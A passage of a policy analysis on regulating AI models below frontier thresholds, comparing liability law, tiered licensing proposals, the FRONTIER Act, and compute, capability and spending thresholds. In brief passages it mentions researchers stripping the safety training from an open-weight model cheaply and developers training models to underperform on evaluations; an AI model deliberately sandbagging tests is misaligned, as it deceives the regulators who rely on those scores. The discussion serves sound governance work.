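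Courts can also demand more than an industry normally does. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugs at the time did not. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without one. A court could make a similar comparison for an AI test. If a $50,000 test would remove a 1% chance of a $20 million loss, it would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, four times its cost. A developer that skipped the test could not easily defend itself by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

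The tugboat case both helps and hurts the argument for relying on existing standards. If common practice does not settle what is reasonable, a developer that follows a published standard might still lose in court. The EU's presumption of conformity gives such a developer more assurance. The 1932 dispute was also about custom and cost, not a written standard. Kierans and colleagues say in one place that voluntary standards "already carry legal force" and in another that they have "potential legal weight". The second description is safer, because developers can only guess how much weight a particular AI standard has until courts have ruled on it.

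Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will have to prove that a defect caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. Constantin presents this as the approach Sacks recommends, but the EU is adding strict liability to the duties in its AI Act, so its experience will not show how well liability works alone.

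### Where liability falls short

Lyons concedes that learning from lawsuits is "slower and messier" than licensing, but he thinks this is worth accepting to get rules that adapt as the technology changes. He may well be right about a model that gives bad tax advice, since the early victims can be compensated and later users benefit from the ruling. But a lawsuit would be a terrible way to learn that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

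Courts can sometimes prevent harm by ordering a company to stop. However, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder to get a court order blocking a frontier model. If he is right, the draft would keep the right to damages but weaken the part of existing law that can prevent harm.

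Proving the cause is also difficult. Lorica asks how anyone would distinguish a fault in the underlying model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. With an open-weight model, more parties can be involved. One company trains the 70-billion-parameter model, another retrains it on medical records, and a clinic offers the result to patients. If a patient is injured, each of the three can blame the others.

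Kierans and colleagues find a partial answer in nuclear law, which holds a plant's operator liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. They would like AI companies to remain clearly responsible for later misuse of their systems. This rule would be drastic for open-weight models. Their developers have deliberately given up control, so a court might hold them responsible for what strangers do with the models. Many people who favour light regulation also favour open release, and would not welcome such liability.

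Secrecy makes the problem worse because, as Kierans and colleagues argue, outsiders cannot easily establish liability when they do not know what a developer tested or how it decided to release a model. California's rules on publishing risk assessments do not cover developers of smaller models. A court can order these developers to hand over test records, but none will exist if they never ran any tests. A modest duty to keep records would therefore strengthen the case for relying on existing law, even though the duty itself would be new.

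The most serious weakness of relying on liability is that the defendant may not be able to pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what victims can recover without limiting the damage an accident can do. A small AI company's assets similarly limit what victims can recover from it, even without a statute.

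Liability is weakest for the small developers that revenue and spending thresholds exempt, because they can lose no more than their assets. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $20,000, since it would be bankrupt after paying the first $20 million. A $100,000 precaution that removes the risk would be worthwhile for society, but not for the company if liability is its only concern. Google or Meta would have to pay for much more of the damage from the same accident.

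Insurance might help, because an insurer that expects to pay a claim has a reason to demand precautions. Lorica finds mandatory insurance interesting but doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history. The Hyperdimensional essay predicts that a frontier lab without an independent safety certificate would struggle to find insurance or large corporate customers. That pressure would not affect a small group that gives its model away, because it would have no customers or insurance to lose.

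Liability should work reasonably well when harms are common, traceable and small enough for someone to pay for, but it works badly for rare disasters. This limitation is acceptable if smaller models cannot cause disasters, so the argument for relying on liability for these models depends heavily on the claim that severe risk is concentrated at the frontier.

### Which companies the rules favour

Lyons argues that established companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups. He was not surprised that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He does not doubt Altman's concern about safety, but he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

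The size of this burden depends on what the regulator checks. Suppose a check costs $1 million per model. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and 20% for one that brings in $5 million. Training the 70-billion-parameter model costs about $23 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the check would add about 4%. A firm that adapts the finished model for $50,000 would pay twenty times that amount for a check. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against checking every adapted version than against checking the original once.

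Delaying a release also costs developers money. The Hyperdimensional essay explains that frontier labs recover much of their training spending in the few months after release, before competition reduces their margins. A model that is behind the frontier at release enters a market where margins are probably thin already, so its developer has less money to cover fees and delays.

Sacks makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models and would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. When the draft bill leaked, 24/7 Wall St. quoted his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

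This worry is reasonable if the threshold is based on compute alone. It is less convincing against Anthropic's framework, which exempts any company below both financial limits, however much compute its models use. If the bill keeps those limits, an ordinary start-up that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP will have no new duties. The revenue limit would also rise with inflation. The worry could still eventually prove right if AI revenue grows fast enough that many more companies pass $500 million.

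The article on 虎嗅网 makes the opposite criticism, that the exemption itself protects the leading companies. They already have safety teams and reporting systems, so the new rules would cost them little. A latecomer pays nothing for compliance while it is small, but has to build these teams and systems when it crosses the threshold, just as it is becoming a serious competitor. A company near the threshold might decide to stay below it.

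However, a company at Anthropic's threshold of $500 million in revenue has substantial resources. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of that revenue. Legislators can also make the increase in requirements more gradual by adding intermediate tiers, as the FRONTIER Act does. OpenAI says it wants to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law", but its proposal does not yet specify the number that would determine which of its competitors have to pay for compliance.

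A cheaper evaluation would ease both complaints, but it might not be worth much. Anthropic's draft sets no licensing requirements for the evaluators who would assess frontier developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Smaller developers have tighter budgets, so they would have even more reason to choose the cheapest one.

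## The case for checks or new standards below the threshold

Some people who oppose leaving smaller models to existing law want governments to regulate AI as they do cars, drugs and food, by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Others think such a check would prove very little, because there is no current standard for how safe a model has to be.

### Five tiers based mostly on ability

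The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five tiers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assigns most systems to a tier by counting how many of three properties they have to a high degree:

- Autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex actions in the world without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
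- Generality means having a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for, and being able to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold qualifies, as does o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 does not.

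| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, who attack the system both with and without access to its internals |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
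| RT3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

Compute is a criterion only for RT4, so training a model with little compute does not exempt it from the other requirements. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with less than 1% of the compute that would put it in RT4, but it would still need at least a government audit in every country where people could use it.

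The institute puts AlphaFold in RT1, because it excels at one narrow task, and o3 in RT2, because it is general and expert. The 70-billion-parameter model is harder to place. As a chatbot about as good as GPT-4, it would be in RT1. If its developer trained it further in step-by-step reasoning until it matched human experts at something, it would move to RT2. If someone then gave it tools and let it work unsupervised, it would be in RT3, and the authorities would want a proof. The institute expected such proofs to come from having AI systems write verifiable code to use in place of neural networks, which would mean replacing the 70-billion-parameter model rather than certifying it.

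A system's tier depends on what counts as "strong". A modern chess program beats every human at chess, so it seems to belong in RT1 and to need a national safety audit. But an earlier four-level table from the Future of Life Institute listed a chess-only system as an example of one that needs no checks. The 2025 examples also put MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games, in the same tier as o3. A regulator would have to correct results like these case by case, and developers could not always predict the outcome.

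RT2 also depends on the authorised level of risk, but the institute doesn't give a number for it. The institute compares the requirement to one in nuclear power, where government-appointed experts must approve a company's estimate of the chance of a meltdown. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to discuss risk tiers, agrees that such estimates are best practice in nuclear safety and aviation. But it recommends systematic qualitative methods where numerical estimates don't work, and says that a complete standard for AI needs further work.

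### Licences and limits on access

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would license activities instead of ranking systems. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, proposes three licences:

- a training licence for developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second;
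- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not significantly increase its abilities.

The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would not need a training licence, and companies building on the model would not need application licences. The data centre would almost certainly need a compute licence. The threshold for that licence, 10¹⁷ operations per second, equals about 333 chips on the European Commission's assumptions, and that many chips would take four years to train this model. Training it faster would require a licensed data centre, which must know who its customers are. The regulator could therefore find out that the model existed, but would not check the model itself.

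ControlAI also proposes prohibitions that apply below its compute thresholds. One would ban any system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous abilities. Read literally, this would require a safety case from every developer, however small, but nobody would review it before release if the model was below 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could act only after release, by deleting the system or prosecuting the developer.

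ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a more recent draft for the UK, drops the training threshold. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers to avoid materially improving their systems' ability to do four things: attack computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology such as weapons. The burden would have to be proportionate to the risk. For example, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model might have to filter hacking material out of its training data. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament, but private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

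*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes tiers that determine who may obtain a model. Anyone could download models in the learning tier. The exploration tier would be for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. In the frontier tier, only vetted organisations would get access, and developers could not publish the weights (the trained parameters). An evaluator would rate each system on four axes: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of the four ratings calls for.

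If the developer offered the 70-billion-parameter model for building applications, the model would be at least in the exploration tier, where the developer might still be allowed to publish the weights. If the developer offered it for autonomous operation, it would be in the frontier tier. Calling it educational could not lower its tier below the one its abilities require. However, the declared purpose does not bind people who download the weights, so they could still run the model autonomously.

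Counting properties and taking the highest axis can give different answers. A narrow trading bot is strong only in autonomy, so the Future of Life Institute would have it audited and let anyone use it. MAIAM would put the same bot in its frontier tier because it acts on its own in financial markets. MAIAM's method is better at catching a system with one very dangerous feature, but it would also restrict many systems that are autonomous but fairly harmless.

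Proposals also differ on who should decide. MAIAM recommends independent evaluation bodies such as national AI safety institutes, and ControlAI would turn those institutes into regulators. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes giving the UK's institute regulatory powers because they would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

Proposals for international agreements disagree even more about smaller models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute limits. One of the four would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would make the 70-billion-parameter model illegal, but the model would fall below every limit on training compute in the other three.

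### Whether a pass would mean much

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. Its detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), separates two questions an examiner can ask: whether the developer follows its own published safety framework (compliance) and whether that framework is good enough (adequacy).

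Suppose a developer's framework promises to test for hacking ability with a 20-question quiz, and the developer gives its model the quiz and publishes the score. An auditor checking compliance would have to pass the developer, even if the quiz could not detect a dangerous model. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, compares a compliance audit to checking that a student's essay is complete and on topic, which is much quicker than judging whether its argument is sound.

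ARI worries that developers are in effect setting their own standards. It says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did, which also supports ARI's worry.

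The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the hardest case for ARI's claim. Fathom, an organisation that welcomed the bill, says it sets a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A licensed evaluator would judge whether the very largest developers achieve this. But the bill penalises these developers for refusing an assessment, withholding information or misreporting, not for inadequate precautions. Officials could require corrections through regulations, or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, as ARI complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the developer decides whether to release a risky model.

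ARI is therefore right that the bill does not directly require adequate precautions, although its claim is a little harsh because the bill would at least have an outsider assess them. The claim also holds only for legislative proposals. The Future of Life Institute's RT2 would require developers to keep risk below an authorised level, although nobody has specified that level.

ARI's proposal would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, because ARI thinks the most salient risks are concentrated there. However, the gap it describes is wider below that threshold. A large frontier developer in California must at least write a framework that someone can criticise, while the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model need not. Sector rules provide a standard for judging uses such as lending, but someone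 checking whether the model gives too much help with a cyberattack would have much less guidance.

ARI's remedy is harder to extend to smaller models. ARI wants the government itself to judge the adequacy of every framework and never delegate the task. It also expects that frontier developers alone will eventually require more examinations than the government can carry out by itself. Judging every smaller model case by case is therefore not feasible.

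Settling adequacy once, when writing the standard, would take less work. Experts could list the dangerous abilities, specify a test for each, and set the score above which a developer must take further precautions. A model that scored below all of them would pass. An ordinary compliance check would then be useful, because the difficult judgement would already have been made in writing the standard. Officials would have to keep the tests up to date, and ARI's rule that protection may never fall below the level already set would help here too.

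### Why the check should come before release

The Future of Life Institute argues that companies in every other sector, "from automobiles and pharmaceuticals to sandwiches", must provide evidence that their products are safe before selling them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) similarly argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models, citing the long US history of pre-release regulation for products that affect health and safety.

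The comparison is looser than it sounds, because a food inspector visits the kitchen but does not approve each sandwich. The institute itself says nobody would want to test nuclear reactors and sandwiches in the same category. Practice in other industries is a reason to expect some evidence of safety from AI developers, but it does not show that the 70-billion-parameter model needs a government audit instead of a declaration by its developer.

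The argument from open weights is stronger. According to MAIAM, a company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit or cut off their access, improve its safeguards, and withdraw it. The company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model finds a dangerous ability a week after publishing the weights, it can warn people but cannot recall the model.

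But publishing the weights also makes a check less informative. MAIAM cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model of the same size, for less than $200 of computing. An evaluator who found that the original refused to help with an attack would have learned little about the version an attacker would use. MAIAM therefore proposes testing whether the safeguards survive deliberate retraining and, if they don't, judging the model by what it can do without them.

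MAIAM accepts this loss of control for models of low capability because a modified copy can do only limited harm and open release has real benefits. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to check an open-weight model only if the model might cause serious harm.

### Too many models, too much delay and unclear criteria

MAIAM notes that public repositories host millions of models, many adapted from far fewer originals. No authority could test them all. According to King, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the centre spent all of it on checks costing $1 million each, it could check 100 models a year.

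Regulators could check the original model and exempt most adaptations, much as ControlAI would automatically approve applications that add no significant capability. This would remove most of the work, but someone would still have to decide which adaptations are significant, and the company making an adaptation has a reason to say it isn't. Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, every country where people can use a model would also audit it, which would be workable only if countries accepted each other's results.

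Critics also object to the delay that government approval would cause. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that concerns about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate but considers government approval the wrong response. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. It also argues, as Lyons does, that small developers would suffer most.

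The economic cost should be smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model, because customers can already use more capable ones, but the unfairness could well be greater, since its developer may have no other product to sell while it waits. Both depend on the kind of check. A developer that runs a published test and signs a declaration does not have to wait for an official. The law could also let the developer release the model if the authority has not objected by a fixed date.

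The objection about vague criteria is the most serious of the three. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the current federal arrangement gives the industry no clear public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous. ARI wants much more regulation than Cato does, but it also complains about unclear safety standards. A published test with a pass mark would partly address both complaints.

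It might not be possible to write a good standard for every hazard. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, identify several problems with drug-style approval for frontier AI, including that the product is hard to define and that the harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities. Both problems extend to smaller models. The 70-billion-parameter model might be one product or thousands, depending on whether its adapted versions count. And a regulator that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster cannot honestly certify that the chance is below an authorised level. It could still test for specific abilities, which is a more modest task.

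### Starting narrow and widening on evidence

A regime could avoid many of these costs by starting with about ten of the largest developers. It would extend to other developers when a smaller developer's model showed a dangerous ability, when a highly capable open-weight model appeared, or when investigators documented serious misuse. Similarly, the European Commission can already designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

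ARI wants the regulator to review its compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a capability-based definition. King would let officials lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, as the Canary Institute's commentary proposes, but he would also let them raise it. He thinks it would be even better if a model could also qualify as a frontier model by scoring high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the Department of Commerce selects. The 70-billion-parameter model could then qualify on its test scores, despite being far below the compute threshold.

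For this to work, someone has to run the benchmarks on models that the law does not yet cover. Developers have little reason to run them voluntarily if a high score brings new duties. A government laboratory could test models after release. That might be soon enough for a hosted model, because the developer could still restrict access. For an open-weight model, the result would come too late to stop the model from spreading and could only change how the regulator treated later models.

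A short mandatory screening test before anyone publishes the weights of a general-purpose model would close much of this gap. Only models that score above a set level would need a full assessment. The test could apply to models above the EU's line of 10²³ FLOP, which would include the 70-billion-parameter model. But the test would itself be a check below the threshold, so even a regime that starts narrow needs at least one such check to catch dangerous open-weight models in time.

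## Whether a threshold can sort models correctly

Any threshold misclassifies models in two ways. It leaves some dangerous models below it, where only lighter duties apply, and places some harmless models above it, whose developers then pay for unnecessary precautions. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. A threshold can keep both small only if what it measures correlates with danger. Nobody has a list of which models are dangerous, so researchers mostly study how closely a threshold tracks capability.

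For models below the threshold, failing to identify a dangerous model matters more than wrongly flagging a safe one. Flagging a safe model wastes money, but a dangerous model that goes undetected is left under rules that weren't written with such models in mind.

### Why compute is attractive, and where it fails

The main advantage of compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Bommasani and colleagues point out that some duties make sense only if the developer knows about them in advance. A developer can hardly follow a rule about training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied. Compute is also hard to dispute, since two people with the same records should reach nearly the same figure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind staff, predicts that the most capable models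 will keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

Compute is less reliable for comparing the abilities of individual models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. On these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would put the two models in different tiers, even though R1 nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks.

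A threshold can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

### Better methods

The best-studied cause of these errors is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. What took 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴, two years later. Threefold is close to the rate of 2.83 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, but most later estimates are higher:

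- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on research from 2024.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, has a central estimate of six, with results from one to 50. Among models at the frontier its central estimate is nine.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest model so far to reach each level of capability, and gets about 60. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI development.)

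Anson Ho reviews this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. His estimate is probably the best one to use, since it covers all of training, including the later stages that most other estimates largely miss, and he is open about how uncertain it is.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a budget that is k times too small becomes large enough after log k ÷ log r years. The table applies this formula to the 70-billion-parameter model's budget of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

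| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁵ FLOP achieved takes, two years later | Wait until 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁵ did | Wait until it achieves what 10²⁶ did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 4 years |
| 3× (illustration) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10²³ | 2.4 months | 14 months |
| 50× (high end) | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 weeks | 8 months |

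On Ho's best guess, a well-made model at the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP would match one at the upper threshold two years earlier. But the range is so wide that a threshold set today could be anywhere from four to 2,500 times too high in two years.

The uncertainty comes mostly from limited data. Many developers don't disclose their compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Ho says one critique of his earlier paper implies the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated.

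Smaller developers may also benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose compute savings grow with the size of the training run. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Ho calculates from these results that efficiency at 10²³ FLOP improved by a factor of only 2.23 a year.

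This would strengthen the case for a compute threshold, but one paper is limited evidence for it. The paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of that conclusion. They also left out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. And training the 70-billion-parameter model takes substantial compute, so its developer should get much of whatever benefit comes with scale.

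### Distillation, thinking time and specialised data

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, saves compute because that model's developer has already used the compute needed for most of the learning. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A later 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. But distillation has limits, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

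Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 0.03% of the compute already used to train the model, too little to trigger any current threshold. Like most current rules, this calculation excludes the compute that went into the teacher.

Epoch AI thinks distillation probably cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but less than tenfold. The savings for a single narrow skill can be much larger, and on a mathematics benchmark they came to several orders of magnitude. The dangers that thresholds are meant to catch often come from narrow skills. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws could be a concern even if it is mediocre at everything else.

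A model can also do better by using more compute when it answers. Reasoning models such as o1 learn to work through a problem at length before replying, and they usually do better with more time. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI probably built o1 from, scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard competition mathematics, while o1 in its high-effort setting scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as the original training. Adding a tenth to the 70-billion-parameter model's training compute would bring it to 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the EU's threshold.

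The rest of the gain comes from computing used to run the model after release, which a training threshold cannot count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US federal one covers it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. However, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that if dangerous results need a great deal of computing at the time of use, only people with large clusters of chips may be able to get them. Tools such as web search and code execution can also raise a model's performance without extra training.

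Specialised training data causes a different sort of error, because it can make a weak model dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer with a strong model and a much weaker one, where only the weaker one was trained on non-public data about biological threats. A compute threshold would put only the stronger model in the top tier, although much of the danger comes from the weaker one, especially if someone uses the two together.

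Lawmakers could improve the measure by counting more kinds of compute. The EU already counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models). But Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions, such as whether a failed training run counts, and how to treat a model that goes on learning after release or one whose design came from a larger model. Each question has several defensible answers, and two states could choose different ones. Compute was attractive because it was a simple number that was hard to dispute, and it becomes less so with each question a law has to settle.

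### Turning a test score into a legal line

Capability thresholds avoid most of this drift because a test measures what a model can do, however it gained the ability. Other industries also have legal thresholds that depend on tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite US children's products, which may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. Two competent laboratories should find about the same amount of lead in the same toy, but a model's score depends much more on how the evaluator runs the test.

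Whoever writes a capability threshold has to choose the tasks, decide how much help the model gets (attempts, time, tools), set a cut-off score, and say what happens when a score's margin of error includes the cut-off. The amount of help alone can determine whether a model scores above the cut-off.

Suppose a law puts a model in the top tier if it can exploit at least half of 100 known flaws in practice software. Suppose also that on each flaw the 70-billion-parameter model succeeds in one attempt out of five, and that the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt per flaw should see a score of about 20%. Another allows five attempts and counts a flaw as exploited if any of them works:

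1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The model scores far below the threshold when it gets one attempt at each task and well above it when it gets five. Both set-ups are reasonable. A single attempt resembles an attack on a system that locks intruders out after one failure, while five attempts resemble an attacker practising on a private copy of the software. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is about eight points for the lower score and nine for the higher, so chance does not explain the gap and adding more tasks would not close it. The law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts.

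Testing on more tasks does help when a score is close to the threshold. A model that scores 54% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and it would take about 600 tasks to be confident that its true score is above 50%. A published margin applies only to the set-up tested, and does not cover what the model might score with a better scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions). Epoch AI (2025), for example, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, plus or minus two points, on a set of software repair tasks using Epoch's own scaffold. Legislators also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when the margin includes the threshold. There will be more false alarms if developers must show that the whole margin is below the threshold, and more misses if the regulator must show that it is all above.

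Combining many tests into an index reduces the dependence on any single test. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could measure frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including private tests that developers cannot prepare for. But an average can hide the ability that matters. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A threshold of 165 would cover only Astra on the overall index and only Fable on the software index. If the concern is cyberattacks, the software index is probably the better guide, and a test of hacking would be better still. Developers might also train a model to underperform on the tests, though the AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this.

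Ball and Ramakrishnan make a more basic objection, that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. They also point out that dangerous properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. An outside evaluator could remove some of this incentive by running the tests whether or not the developer wanted them, but would need a rule for which models to test, which the threshold was supposed to provide.

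### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or who plans to in the current one.

They argue that legislators would not have to revise a spending threshold for companies as often, because large companies change more slowly than models do. A covered company also could not escape its duties by making a smaller model. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have been outside California's vetoed SB 1047, while a spending threshold would have covered its developer. The law would also not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

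Some risks come from the developer rather than from any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

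A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a split would be obvious. Their test counts only spending on developing advanced AI, so it would also exclude huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

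The harder objection is that capable models can come from small firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as evidence that thresholds based on company size may overlook important developers. At about $23 million a run, a company could train the 70-billion-parameter model more than forty times in a year for less than $1 billion in computing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Not all of their developers are small, but some spend far less than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

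Epoch AI doubts that firms with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that the newest risks will appear at the largest companies first. But a smaller firm could build a dangerous model some months later, once it reaches the level at which the leaders' models became dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating large companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They say "we do not have any very good answer" for how to govern risky systems behind the frontier. Their proposal is a good way to choose which companies to supervise most closely, but it gives no assurance that the models left out are safe.

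### Using compute to decide whom to test

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to test. Pistillo and colleagues favour some version of this, as does Ansari. If the test results then set the tier, the design works well against false alarms, because a large but harmless model can be tested and moved to a lower tier. It doesn't catch dangerous models below the compute line, because they are never tested.

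The compute threshold in such a design should therefore be much lower than one that triggers heavy duties directly. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law requires testing from 10²⁴. The hundredfold margin would last about four years if the compute needed for that ability fell threefold a year, two years if it fell at Ho's best-guess rate, and 14 months at the top of his range. Evaluators would test both R1 and the 70-billion-parameter model. Distillation and longer thinking would shorten that time, and a weak model with dangerous specialised data could still escape testing, so the law would also need a way to require tests of a model regardless of its compute.

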